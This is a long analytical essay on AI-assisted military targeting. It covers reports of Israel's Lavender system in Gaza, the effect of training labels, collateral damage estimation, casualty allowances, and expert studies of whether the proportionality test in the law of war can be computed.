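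Some of the officers defended the system. One argued that an army has to accept some errors because in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant. B. said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right about grieving soldiers, but a fairer comparison for Lavender is the army's procedure in earlier wars, when, according to the same group of officers, it cross-checked the evidence against each person it meant to kill at home. Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), the Spanish edition of the report, states that by the time of publication the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes, partly under American pressure.

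### The army's reply and the later testimony

The army denied the main claim on the day the report appeared (The Washington Times, 2024). In its full statement, published in The Guardian, it said that it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. It said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and further restrictions in the army's directives. The army said it also assesses the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually. In a longer explanation that June, it repeated that an entry in the database does not by itself make anyone a lawful target.

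Some of the disagreement could arise because the army describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. An analyst under pressure may spend only 20 seconds on an independent examination that the directives require. But the officers also said that the army itself had dropped the requirement to check, which contradicts the army's account.

The army and the officers also disagree about whether the army had a system for predicting who is a militant, and some of the evidence on this doesn't depend on anonymous sources. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, "Col. Yoav", gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University, and +972 and Local Call later obtained the footage and slides. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to lists of known militants, and said that the army had first used it in May 2021. "We rank the results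 and determine the threshold," he said. This makes the army's denial difficult to accept, but he also insisted that people "of flesh and blood take the decisions", which agrees with the army's statement. The lecture took place months before the war and can't confirm anything about it, so the 37,000 names, the falling threshold and the 20 seconds still rest on the officers' word. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge such reports unless the army opens its systems to them.

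In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary in which 24 Israeli soldiers and officers describe surveillance, the selection of targets and strikes that they expected to kill civilians. The directors had already published some of these accounts as articles (Danan, 2026, *Documentary alleging Israel committed wanton killing in Gaza gets standing ovation*). The film adds witnesses but is therefore not a fully separate check on the original report. The army responded that nobody can verify who the witnesses are or whether they served in the roles they describe. It added that only people, never AI, select and approve strikes (The Jerusalem Post, *'NAZA' documentary wins Special Jury Prize in Venice with Gaza war claims*). Its spokesman asked to see the whole film so that the army could answer each allegation (Jewish News, *New documentary about IDF strikes in Gaza causes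 anger in Israel*).

A different reporter, Yaniv Kubovich, gathered testimony for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. According to the summary in Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*, a former intelligence soldier said that reservists with no intelligence background had joined the search for minor targets and marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. Another veteran said that the army was striking Hamas drivers. These witnesses described people choosing targets by hand, so their accounts don't confirm how Lavender worked. They do suggest that a loose idea of who belonged to Hamas was common among the staff and did not come from the software.

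### The choice of training label

A training label is the category people attach to each example before a program learns from it. The label "militant" depends on someone first deciding who counts as one, whereas whether a picture shows a tank is a plain matter of fact.

One of Abraham's sources had worked with the data scientists who trained Lavender. He said that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and other employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. Hamas governed Gaza, so its employees included firefighters and rescue workers. The status of the police is disputed. After the Gaza war of 2008–09, Israel argued that the Gaza police belonged to Hamas's armed forces, but a UN inquiry led by the judge Richard Goldstone found that they were a civilian agency. A programmer who labels police officers as militants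 in the training data takes Israel's side in this dispute, perhaps unknowingly.

The source added that the loose label would also lead Lavender to pick out civilians who had nothing to do with Hamas. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of fighters regularly hurry to buildings just after an air strike, compared with 80 per cent of rescue workers and 2 per cent of other residents. If the training examples are 1,000 fighters, 50 of them show this behaviour. That makes it 2.5 times as common among the examples as among other residents, so it multiplies a person's odds of being a "militant" by 2.5. If 100 of the fighters are replaced with rescue workers, the number showing the behaviour rises to 45 + 80 = 125, and the factor rises to 6.25. A neighbour who always runs to help dig people out would then be rated much more likely to be a militant, although neither he nor any fighter has changed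 his behaviour.

Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, identify Lavender's method as positive-unlabelled learning, in which a program is trained on confirmed members of a category and a mass of people whose status is unknown. Woodcock, a lawyer, and Rehak, a computer scientist, worked from press reports, so this is their reading of how Lavender works and not new evidence. If they are right, the definition of who may be a target depended almost entirely on the list of "known militants", because the training data included no confirmed civilians.

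Different labels would have produced different scores. With a list of people who had recently fired on soldiers, the rating would have estimated something like direct participation. With a list of people on the military wing's payroll, it would have estimated membership, and a list of everyone on any Hamas payroll would have included teachers and rubbish collectors. These ratings would all run from 1 to 100 and look alike on a screen, but whoever assembles the list chooses which people an army will consider killing. Moral liability can't be used as a label because nobody has a list of people whose liability is already known.

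The label also affects what the reported sample check could have shown. Abraham describes the 90 per cent as accuracy about "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere describes the other 10 per cent as people outside its military wing. If the checkers used the first, looser standard, they would have counted a firefighter on a Hamas payroll as correctly identified.

B.'s remark about the "bar" covers two different changes. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 means accepting weaker evidence that someone is a militant. Defining "militant" more broadly means that people who were never fighters can be listed, even when the evidence that they fit the definition is strong. B. said that the broader definition brought in police officers and civil defence workers, who "don't really endanger soldiers". More accurate software would not have kept them off the list, because they met that definition.

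### Four hard cases

The table applies the four notions and the law to four people. The last column assumes that each person's side is fighting an unjust war, since on McMahan's view none of them would otherwise be liable.

| | Dangerous now | Behaves like a fighter | Belongs to the group | Lawful to attack | Liable, on McMahan's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook in an armed group | No | Largely | Yes, in the ordinary sense | Disputed | Doubtful |
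| Villager forced to drive rockets to their launcher | Yes | Yes | No | Probably, during the drive | Barely, if at all |
| Fighter who is surrendering | No | Yes, until a moment ago | Yes | No | No longer |
| Farmer with a rifle | Not to soldiers | In one respect | No | No | No |

A cook for an armed group sleeps where the fighters sleep and is in their group chats, so a program that scores people by their resemblance to fighters would rate him almost as highly as them. The ICRC's guidance protects him unless he also fights, while the broader membership test makes him a target. Walzer would spare civilians who supply what soldiers need to live, such as food, but allow attacks on those who make what soldiers need to fight. That protects a civilian caterer but not a cook who has enlisted in an army, because he is still a soldier. McMahan would look at how much the cook contributes to an unjust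 threat, and cooking doesn't contribute much.

Law and morality differ most over the forced driver. Under the ICRC's guidance, driving ammunition to an active firing position is direct participation, whereas taking it from a factory to a port is not. The guidance also accepts that people who take part under coercion can lose their protection, because the conditions concern the act and not the person's willingness. So attacking him may be lawful even though he is driving at gunpoint. On McMahan's account, coercion reduces his responsibility, perhaps to nothing, but a camera above the village could not distinguish him from a volunteer. Killing him to stop the truck might still be right if the rockets would kill many people, even though he had not lost his right to live.

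A fighter who is surrendering may have the highest score of the four, and the score may be entirely accurate, because he belongs to the group and his record shows it. But he is protected because he is surrendering now, and that information has to reach whoever can stop the attack. A system built on phone records cannot detect raised hands. A camera might record them, but someone must have decided beforehand that they outweigh everything else in the score. If surrender is only averaged in with the other factors, a long enough record of fighting could outweigh it.

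The farmer carries his rifle because thieves have been taking his goats. Defending himself or his animals against thieves is not taking part in the war, and nothing in his phone records connects him with an armed group. The drone's camera shows an armed man walking through a field at night. A program that averages a low rating from the phone with a high one from the camera might give him 55 out of 100. He would then fall below a targeting threshold of 60, but he would be above it if it were lowered to 50 the next day because the list of targets had run short.

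## People nearby: how expected civilian harm is estimated

A high score for the truck or its driver does not reflect the danger to the families in the two houses. Armed forces estimate this danger separately, in a step called collateral damage estimation. Analysts work out how large an area the strike would endanger, who is likely to be in it, and how likely those people are to be hurt. The result helps determine which level of command must approve the attack.

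### The American method

One detailed public description is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction the Pentagon released under freedom of information law. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a July 2024 edition, so some details may have changed. Analysts still qualify in the method after five days of training.

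The Joint Chiefs of Staff's edition of 2009 reduces the method to five questions:

- Is the object a legitimate military target?
- Are there civilians, or objects that the law protects, within range of the weapon's effects?
- Would another weapon or way of attacking spare them and still achieve the mission?
- If not, how many civilians would the attack injure or kill?
- Would that harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

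Analysts work through up to five levels of assessment. They begin by drawing a zone around the target, wide enough to cover the effects of almost any conventional American weapon, and look for civilians and civilian buildings inside it. If there are none, they rate the risk "low" and stop. Otherwise they repeat the check for particular weapons, and then with restrictions on how those weapons are used, which usually makes the zone smaller. At the first three levels, "low" means that an unprotected person outside the zone has less than a 10 per cent chance of serious injury.

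Analysts estimate casualties only at the fifth level, which they reach if they cannot keep civilians out of the zone, or in special cases such as a target that civilians also use. For each building, they multiply the floor area inside the zone by the expected number of people per thousand square feet, and then by a factor for how likely those people are to be hurt. The expected density comes from a table that lists typical values by building type for day, night and special events, but analysts can use better information if someone has been watching the place. They add up the results for all the buildings and round up to a whole number.

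The commander compares this total with a cutoff in the rules of engagement, the orders that govern the use of force in that operation. If the total is above the cutoff, the case goes to a higher level for review, unless that level has delegated its authority. If it is above the cutoff only at night, analysts can rate the strike "low" provided it takes place by day.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that their method assumes weapons work as designed. It also leaves out people walking or driving past, and secondary explosions, such as rockets going off on the back of a truck. Secondary explosions can do more harm than the bomb itself. *Warriors and War Algorithms*, a paper by an American air force officer (Thorne, 2020), describes a 2015 coalition strike on an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Iraq, where the explosives stored inside caused a reported 70 civilian casualties. The Joint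 Chiefs' instruction forbids analysts to present their estimate as a precise "casualty count". The French armed forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), likewise describes its own method as a tool to support decisions, not a restrictive framework.

### The number for the truck

Suppose six people live in each of the two houses, half of them are at home during the day, and anyone at home has a 0.3 chance of being killed if the attacker hits the truck. Six of the twelve residents are then at home during the day, so the expected number of deaths is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. At night, 90 per cent are at home. Now suppose one of the houses shelters 30 people instead of six, because relatives have fled there from a town under bombardment.

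| Situation | People at home | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Day, six residents in each house | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1.8 |
| Night, six residents in each house | 5.4 + 5.4 = 10.8 | 3.24 |
| Day, one house shelters 30, half of them out | 15 + 3 = 18 | 5.4 |
| Day, one house shelters 30, all of them in | 30 + 3 = 33 | 9.9 |

The last row may be more realistic than the one above it, since people who have fled their homes often have no job or field to go to. The truck, the weapon and the distance to the houses are the same in all four rows. To raise the estimate from 1.8 to 5.4 by changing only the chance of death, an analyst would have to raise that chance from 0.3 to 0.9. Engineers can test weapons, so an error that large seems less likely than a failure to notice that a house is full of refugees. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends mostly on knowing who is in the houses.

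A commander who sees only the average also cannot tell how likely each possible death toll is. If the six people in the first row lived or died independently, the chance of all six dying would be less than one in a thousand. But people in the same house tend to die together. If each house had a 0.3 chance of collapsing and killing everyone inside, the expected number of deaths would still be 1.8, yet all six would die in 9 per cent of such strikes and nobody would die in 49 per cent.

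None of these figures includes the men in the truck. If there is a one in ten chance that the truck is carrying pipes and the two men are villagers, and the strike would certainly kill them, that adds 0.2 expected civilian deaths. The American method treats identification as a separate question, so its casualty estimate would leave these deaths out. If the truck was carrying pipes, any neighbours killed would also have died for no military gain.

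Suppose the local commander may approve any strike with an estimate below 3. The daytime figure of 1.8 rounds up to 2, so he can approve a daytime strike himself. The night figure rounds up to 4, so a night strike has to go to a higher command. With refugees in the house, the daytime strike should go there too, but referral depends on the estimate, so if nobody knows about the refugees, the commander will see a 2 and approve the strike.

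### Counting people with software

According to Thorne, a common source for the density tables is a population map that an American national laboratory updates every year. The map divides the world into squares about a kilometre across and reflects peacetime habits, so it becomes less accurate once a war begins and people move. A single square might cover the whole village, so the map could not show which house was full.

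Software can update such figures much faster. Thorne gives two non-military examples that he thinks armed forces could build on. Stanford researchers estimated income and other characteristics of neighbourhoods in 200 American cities from the vehicles visible in 50 million street photographs. Another group recorded more than 100 million paths taken by pedestrians through crowded railway stations. The cars and commuters were in plain view of the cameras, whereas people under bombardment are likely to be indoors. Thorne also notes that surveillance aircraft are scarce in wartime, so many places would get no updated count.

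Israel has used software in Gaza that combines drone footage with mobile phone signals to estimate how many civilians are in an area, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald. One soldier said that his unit had to use such a program for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Its analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby mast to estimate how many people were in the district, then divided this estimate by the number who were supposed to live there. If the result for a building was 25 per cent or less, the system showed a green light, and the case could go to a commander for a decision.

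The soldier objected that the formula missed children without phones, and anyone whose phone was off or had a flat battery. If 400 of a district's 1,000 residents have stayed but only 200 of them have a working phone, the program would calculate 20 per cent and show green, although the true figure is 40 per cent. Even a correct average for the district could be badly wrong for one building, because people who stay may gather in the same few houses. For a house with six registered residents, 20 per cent gives about one person, when there might be 30 inside.

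The soldier thought that phoning residents, as the army might have done without AI, would have been slower but more accurate. The army told the Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". The method the soldier described fails in predictable ways during a siege. Where most people have a charged phone, a live count may well be better than a year-old table, though that is a low standard. This is one soldier's account of one campaign, so it does not show how the army made its other estimates.

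More data can also make people too confident. Thorne worries that commanders will treat a probability as a certainty and approve strikes more readily. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* raises the related problem of anchoring, in which a person given a number stays too close to it when making a judgement. An officer who has seen "1.8" on a screen may give too little weight to a vague report that the village has more people in it than usual.

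### Official counts and deaths on the ground

The obvious way to check these estimates is to compare them with the number of people who died. The best-known field investigations instead check whether armed forces know how many civilians they have killed.

The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal spent 18 months on the first large ground survey of the American-led coalition's air strikes on Islamic State in Iraq. They visited bombed sites in three northern areas and interviewed survivors and witnesses. They gave the coalition the coordinates of the 103 strikes they had identified to find out which were its own. By the coalition's count, 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or about one in 157, as Democracy Now! (2017) reported. Khan and Gopal found civilian deaths in one strike out of five, a rate 31 times the coalition's figure.

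A headline summary in *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), from the civilian casualty monitor Airwars, described this gap as up to 31 times as many deaths. But the figure compares the share of strikes that killed civilians, not the number of people killed. For deaths across Iraq, Common Dreams (2017) set the coalition's count of 466 against Airwars' estimate of at least 3,000, more than six times as many. The comparison of strikes is not exact either, because the journalists studied three places and the coalition's rate covers the whole country. Still, if the true national rate were only a tenth of what the journalists found, one strike in 50 would have killed civilians, about three times the official rate.

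Some deaths go uncounted because of poor records. A coalition officer told Khan and Gopal (2018) that the coalition had "100 percent accountability" for where its weapons fell, but their article, *The human tragedies of 'precision' bombings*, found that this was not always true. Other deaths go uncounted because the attacker misidentified the target. In September 2015 the coalition mistook the Rezzo family's home for an Islamic State headquarters and killed four of the family, which officials eventually admitted. An analyst who believes a house is a headquarters has no reason to list the people inside as civilians, before or after the strike.

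The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2009 instruction noted that most collateral damage incidents came from misidentified targets, and later cases fit that pattern. WNYC's *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths*, an interview with Khan, cites her article about a case in which a "heavy object" being dragged into a building was in fact a child. In Kabul in 2021, American drone operators mistook water bottles for explosives and an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, for a suicide bomber. Larry Lewis, who has worked on every official American study of civilian harm, conservatively estimates that there was at least one civilian casualty incident a week for over 20 years, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lost Innocents* (2022).

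Khan's later work drew on the Pentagon's own casualty assessments. The New York Times' *The Civilian Casualty Files* (2021) analysed these records together to look for patterns, which officials admitted they had never done. Its reporters also visited more than 100 sites, both where the military had dismissed reports of civilian deaths and where it had accepted them. The military counted 1,417 civilians killed in Iraq and Syria, and the reporters found hundreds of deaths it had missed. They chose a sample of cases, so their work does not give a reliable total.

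Official records can also attribute civilian deaths to forces that did not cause them. The Intercept (2021) checked 11 strikes in which the Pentagon had belatedly acknowledged killing 50 civilians, and found that American forces had not carried out nine of the strikes.

None of these investigations measures the error in the estimates made before the strikes. Analysts might have correctly predicted four deaths from a strike that was later recorded as killing nobody. But an armed force cannot check its predictions against deaths it has not counted. A program trained on the official records would repeat their mistakes. If the records listed the dead in a misidentified house as fighters, the program would learn that strikes on similar houses kill no civilians.

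Critics quoted in Defense Daily want the Pentagon to compare its estimates of civilian harm with outcomes and correct the model if it is consistently too high or too low. They point out that this could give commanders more freedom where the model exaggerates the danger. The Pentagon replies that its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. Such analysis is probably more informative about blast damage than about who was in the building. In Britain, *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm as it plans to automate more of its targeting.

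### Casualty allowances

A fixed casualty allowance is a number of expected civilian casualties that commanders accept in advance for a class of strikes. The American cutoff value was a mild version. It mainly determined who decided on a strike, since a higher commander could still approve one above the cutoff, and one below it still had to be proportionate. The Pentagon dropped the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch regretted this, and told Defense Daily that setting such a number requires commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable before they start.

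The allowances alleged in Gaza are much larger and depend on the rank of the person targeted. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli army, told the Washington Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. According to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, the ratio rose in the war that began in 2023 to about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member, and far more for senior ones. The New York Times reported a figure of 20. The intelligence officers who described Lavender to Abraham also gave a figure of 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and said the army had several times accepted more than 100 for a senior commander. These reports broadly agree, but some may come from the same soldiers.

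The army says its assessments of collateral damage comply with the law of armed conflict. It also says it assesses each target individually, which does not strictly contradict the soldiers' account, because an army could set an upper limit of 15 and still require an officer to judge each strike below it. The important question is whether officers made that judgement or treated any number up to 15 as already approved.

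With an allowance of 15, a strike on the truck would be within the limit in every row of the table, including the one with 9.9 expected deaths. Learning about the refugees would change the estimate but not whether the strike could go ahead. Better counting can protect people only if the limit is low enough for the count to affect the decision, or if someone is willing to refuse a strike that is within the limit. A limit on each strike also doesn't limit the total. A hundred strikes with 1.8 expected deaths each would kill about 180 civilians, and none of the strikes would go to a higher command, because each is below the cutoff of 3. Software that finds targets faster can therefore increase the number of civilian deaths while every strike stays within its allowance.

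Setting such numbers in advance can be reasonable. A senior commander can set them calmly, with lawyers in the room, and the limits can restrain a tired or angry officer who would otherwise accept more deaths. They also make a family's safety less likely to depend on who is on duty. But whoever sets the number is making a moral decision about cases nobody has seen yet, without knowing whether the militant will be firing a rocket or asleep, or whether the neighbours would be gone in an hour. Someone still has to consider those facts when the case arises, and an officer who has been told that 15 deaths are acceptable has less reason to look for them.

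## Military value and its comparison with civilian harm

To judge whether an attack on the truck would be proportionate, the commander has to compare the estimated 1.8 deaths with the concrete and direct military advantage expected from the attack. No sensor measures this advantage, and a threat score is a poor substitute for it.

### Value and danger

Suppose the launcher on the truck works, but its rockets won't arrive until tomorrow. It threatens nobody today, yet destroying it might spare a town a week of bombardment. A lone gunman on a roof could kill a soldier in the next minute, but the enemy has thousands like him, and his death would barely affect the campaign. Stopping him still brings some military advantage, since many military lawyers count the safety of the attacker's own troops as part of that advantage. A threat score that ranks him above the launcher may be right about which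 target needs attention first, but it would be a bad guide to which one justifies more risk to nearby civilians.

In the procedure that the United States and NATO use, staffs rank targets by how much their loss would help to achieve the commander's objectives. American doctrine distinguishes high-value targets, which the enemy commander needs for his own plan, from high-payoff targets, whose loss would most help the attacker's plan. A headquarters may be vital to the enemy and still be low on the attacker's list, for instance if the attacker wants to leave someone in charge who can order a surrender.

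The value of an object can also change within hours. Suppose an enemy division can retreat over either of two bridges, and trapping it is worth 100 points. Destroying the first bridge might be worth 10, because the division could still use the other. Destroying the second would then be worth 90. If the division crosses during the night, the remaining bridge is worth almost nothing by morning. A database that gave each bridge a fixed value of 50 would be wrong at every stage.

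This matters for proportionality. Suppose the attack on each bridge would kill five civilians. The first attack alone would kill five people for 10 points, which may look excessive, while the two together would kill ten for 100. Several states, including Britain and Germany, declared when they joined Additional Protocol I that they would assess the advantage of an attack as a whole and not only its separate parts. This makes sense for the bridges, but it also leaves room for abuse, because almost any target contributes something to a large enough plan.

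### Can the comparison be computed?

If the proportionality test were a calculation, it might permit an attack when

H ≤ k × A

where H is the expected civilian harm, A is the military advantage, and k is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. Analysts can estimate H, if not very well. The difficulty is with the other side. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be, this coefficient," Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a public policy professor at the Hebrew University, says of k in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*.

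People who think the test cannot be computed usually give three reasons. One is that military advantage and civilian harm have no common unit. Advantage consists of things like ground, time and broken supply lines, while harm consists of deaths, injuries and lost homes. Philosophers call two goods incommensurable when no single scale measures both.

But people often compare unlike goods. A government deciding how much to spend on a safer road junction is trading money against lives. Psychologists have also given people wartime dilemmas in which bombing civilians would bring an earlier surrender and save soldiers. Such bombing would be a crime, but the answers show how people make these trade-offs. Many chose compromises between the extremes, and their choices across different versions were consistent with a single order of preference. So comparison seems possible. The results don't give a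 value for k, however, because one person can consistently trade one civilian for two soldiers while another consistently trades one for twenty.

In a comment published with *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), the Israeli law professor Mordechai Kremnitzer suggests converting military advantage into lives saved wherever possible, so that it can be compared with civilian harm in the same unit. If the launcher would fire 20 rockets this week, and on average one rocket in ten kills somebody, destroying it saves two lives, against 1.8 expected deaths in the houses. Kremnitzer admits that such estimates are hard to make. If the enemy has spare launchers and is short of rockets, destroying this one might save nobody. Even when advantage and harm are both measured in lives, the officer has to decide whether his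 own side's soldiers count for as much as the enemy's civilians.

Another reason is that "excessive" expresses a norm. Measuring the harm more precisely will not show when it becomes too much, just as measuring a wage will not show whether it is fair. One objection is that the law often replaces a norm with a number. The law uses a blood-alcohol limit to define who is unfit to drive, for example. States could in principle agree on a table of acceptable deaths for each type of target, and commanders already work with numerical limits.

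The American cutoff served mainly to send cases to a higher commander. A number that is useful for deciding which strikes need review may be a poor basis for deciding whether a strike is acceptable. A legislature set the alcohol limit for drivers, and that limit does little harm if it stops a few people who were fit to drive. Nobody with comparable authority has set a limit for war. A table would also need updating whenever a target's military value changed, as it did with the bridges.

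The remaining reason is the legal standard, which is usually what a reasonable military commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of an international tribunal used this standard, and many lawyers have adopted it. On this view, the law requires a person's judgement, and a calculation cannot replace it.

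A supporter of computation can answer that the standard turns proportionality into a prediction. Given enough past decisions, software could learn what reasonable commanders conclude, much as it learns which loans a bank approves. This objection is harder to dismiss than the other two, but it treats typical decisions as reasonable ones. If most commanders in an army are used to killing 15 civilians for one junior militant, a program trained on their decisions will predict approval, even though all of them may be wrong. The prediction also requires some agreement among reasonable commanders, which researchers can test.

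### The experts' numbers

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested it with an experiment. Statman and colleagues had published detailed figures from the experiment in Hebrew the year before. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. The officers had served for 17 years on average, and about 62 per cent had combat experience.

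All participants read two scenarios from a war in which country B has invaded country A without justification. In one, A can attack B's general headquarters, which would seriously weaken B's ability to run the war. In the other, the target is a relatively small air base, and B has two more. Both targets are close to a densely populated area, and participants were to assume that A had no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. Those who accepted the target as legitimate had to state how many civilian deaths would be permissible: none, almost any number, or up to a maximum they named. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer.

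Academics and officers chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, which suggests that they understood the principle. The table shows the answers of those who named a maximum. The median is the middle answer, and the range covers the middle half of the answers.

| | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: range | Air base: median | Air base: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50–500 | 50 | 15–100 |
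| Officers | 50 | 30–200 | 50 | 20–100 |
| Public | 47.5 | 10–100 | 40 | 12–100 |

About a quarter of these academics would permit no more than 50 deaths for the headquarters, and about a quarter would permit 500 or more. A few people named enormous numbers, so the officers' average for the headquarters was over 11,000, although their median was 50.

Statman and colleagues found little difference between lawyers and philosophers, or between officers with and without combat experience. Nationality made a large difference. The American academics and officers permitted more deaths than their foreign counterparts and agreed less among themselves. As a practical test, the researchers counted a group as agreeing if its range was no wider than its median. No national group of experts passed. The non-American academics came closest, with a range 1.15 times their median for the headquarters, while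 the American officers' range was 5.43 times theirs.

The experts agreed more about the direction in which the limit should move. On average, academics and officers permitted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, while the public did not reliably do so. This fits an earlier experiment by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016), *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, in which 331 legal experts judged targeted killings and responded to the facts that ought to matter. In the formula's terms, the experts seem to agree that a larger A permits a larger H, but they do not share a value of k. However, the officers' median was the same for both targets, which weakens the evidence for even this agreement.

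The size of the disagreement is also uncertain. Only 66 academics and 99 officers named a maximum for the headquarters. Kremnitzer points out that the participants may have imagined different military advantages, because the scenarios described the advantage only in general terms. A fuller briefing, or a discussion with colleagues and a legal adviser, might have narrowed the range. But the table leaves out everyone who answered "none" or "almost any number", so the disagreement among all the participants was wider than it shows.

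Some irrelevant details also affected the answers. For example, the order of the two scenarios influenced the academics, though the researchers found no such effects among the officers. In *The Problem with Proportionality in War*, Quist reports that the psychologist Paul Slovic and the law professor Amichai Cohen worry more generally that commanders rely too much on gut instinct and emotion. If they are right, human judgement is not a very high standard for a machine to meet.

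### Consistency without an agreed answer

The experiment gives supporters of automation a good argument. At least half of the academics in the table would allow an attack on the headquarters that would kill 100 people, and at least a quarter would forbid it. If officers vary as much, whether those 100 people live depends on who is on duty. A program would give the same answer to the same case every time, regardless of which scenario it was given first.

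But someone has to choose the limit that the program applies. A programmer who used the median of the academics' answers would set it at 125 deaths, while one who used the mean would set it at 2,027, which is 16 times as high. Either program would be consistent, which is valuable if its limit is roughly right. If the limit is much too high, the program will repeat the mistake in every attack, with no officer who might refuse to carry it out.

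I would not conclude that no limit is better than another, because experts can disagree about a question that has an answer.

 

The disagreement does count against software that would decide the cases in the middle, because its designers would have no agreed answers to build in. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, argues that the disagreement also casts serious doubt on human experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, the tradition that judges conduct by the character it expresses. This may help describe a conscientious commander, but it is hard to see how it would help him choose between 50 and 500.

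In another comment published with the Hebrew report, Cohen argues that looking for a number is a mistake and that the rule protects civilians mainly by requiring care. Besides taking the usual precautions, he says, a commander must leave the decision to whoever knows most about the danger to civilians, and investigate afterwards. He writes that in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone of breaking the rule, the attackers had not taken all the precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone for excessive harm alone. Software could check whether some of these steps were taken. The weakness of his approach is that an army could follow every step and still kill far too many people.

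Kremnitzer would keep the comparison, but he suggests checking it by asking how many deaths among one's own civilians would seem acceptable if the enemy attacked a similar target for a similar gain. An officer who would permit 200 deaths in the enemy's city but only 20 in his own learns that his judgement is inconsistent, although he still doesn't know which number is right.

Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan note that experts do agree in extreme cases, where the harm is very small or very large relative to the military advantage gained. They think the treaty's drafters may have had only such cases in mind when they wrote "excessive". A program could use this limited agreement to warn an officer when almost any expert would reject an attack. But officers might come to treat the absence of a warning as permission.

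### Counting since Vietnam

Armed forces were turning judgements about war into numbers long before they had machine learning. In Vietnam, American advisers graded thousands of villages every month for the Hamlet Evaluation System, which was meant to measure how far the government had secured the countryside. The statistics were innovative, but the grades depended on subjective impressions, and some people manipulated them. Robert McNamara was defence secretary for much of the war, and critics later gave his name to the "McNamara fallacy", the mistake of relying on what one can measure and treating everything else as unimportant.

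The military began using the term "collateral damage" in the same period. Methods for estimating it first covered buildings and infrastructure, and later civilian deaths. In the 1990s, American planners developed network-centric warfare, which links sensors, commanders and weapons so that forces can act faster on shared information. After 2001, analysts used software nicknamed "Bugsplat" to estimate the harm from strikes, and commanders applied casualty cutoffs that reportedly ranged from zero to 30.

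Some lawyers argue that the numbers have encouraged commanders to treat civilian deaths as a quantity to optimise, and to ask whether the harm would be excessive before taking every feasible precaution against it. The law requires the precautions first. On this view, AI would extend the habit to many more decisions, at greater speed.

History shows that numbers can mislead, but also that an army that doesn't count can kill civilians without having to notice. The bomber fleets of the Second World War destroyed whole cities with no collateral damage estimate. An estimate of 30 deaths at least gives a lawyer or a senior officer something to object to. An army can keep counting and guard against the McNamara fallacy by asking what its numbers leave out, such as the hospital without power or the family without a home.

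### How a recommendation changes the judgement

The lawyer Woodcock, who analysed Lavender with Rehak, distinguishes software that recommends a proportionality decision to commanders from software that only gives them information for making one.

A system that recommends an attack as proportionate relies on statistical patterns in earlier cases. The commander must judge the particular case by valuing the lives at risk and deciding which circumstances matter. Woodcock concludes that the two processes differ so much that such systems are unfit for assessing proportionality, even when a person makes the final decision. She also regards reasonableness as a standard that commanders learn and maintain together through training, experience and argument. If they came to rely on a system's recommendations, the practice that gives the standard its meaning would change.

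In the truck example, an officer without a recommendation has to ask what destroying the launcher would achieve today, and whether that is worth the lives of two people in the houses. If she instead reads "proportionate: 87%", she is more likely to ask whether she has a good enough reason to overrule the software. She may never consider that the rockets arrive tomorrow and that the truck could be on an empty road by then.

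A commander's staff and legal adviser also make recommendations, so advice itself can't be the problem. But an adviser can explain which facts persuaded her and can change her mind when the commander mentions the empty road. A program that showed similar past cases and the reasons people gave for their decisions might be less open to Woodcock's objection than one that showed a percentage. Her argument is also largely conceptual. There is some evidence that doctors become worse at detecting cancer after relying on AI support, but it is uncertain how far this applies to commanders.

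Woodcock's concern about systems that supply information is more moderate. Their designers influence a commander's reasoning by choosing what she sees, and the data may be unreliable or biased in ways that she cannot detect. Thorne is more hopeful and argues that AI can help commanders foresee the effects of a strike, including indirect harm to civilians that they would otherwise have missed, and so apply proportionality better. The two views are partly compatible. Better foresight improves the estimate of H, and sometimes of A, but it does not determine k. A commander who learns that a strike would cut off a clinic's water is better informed, but she must still decide whether to strike.

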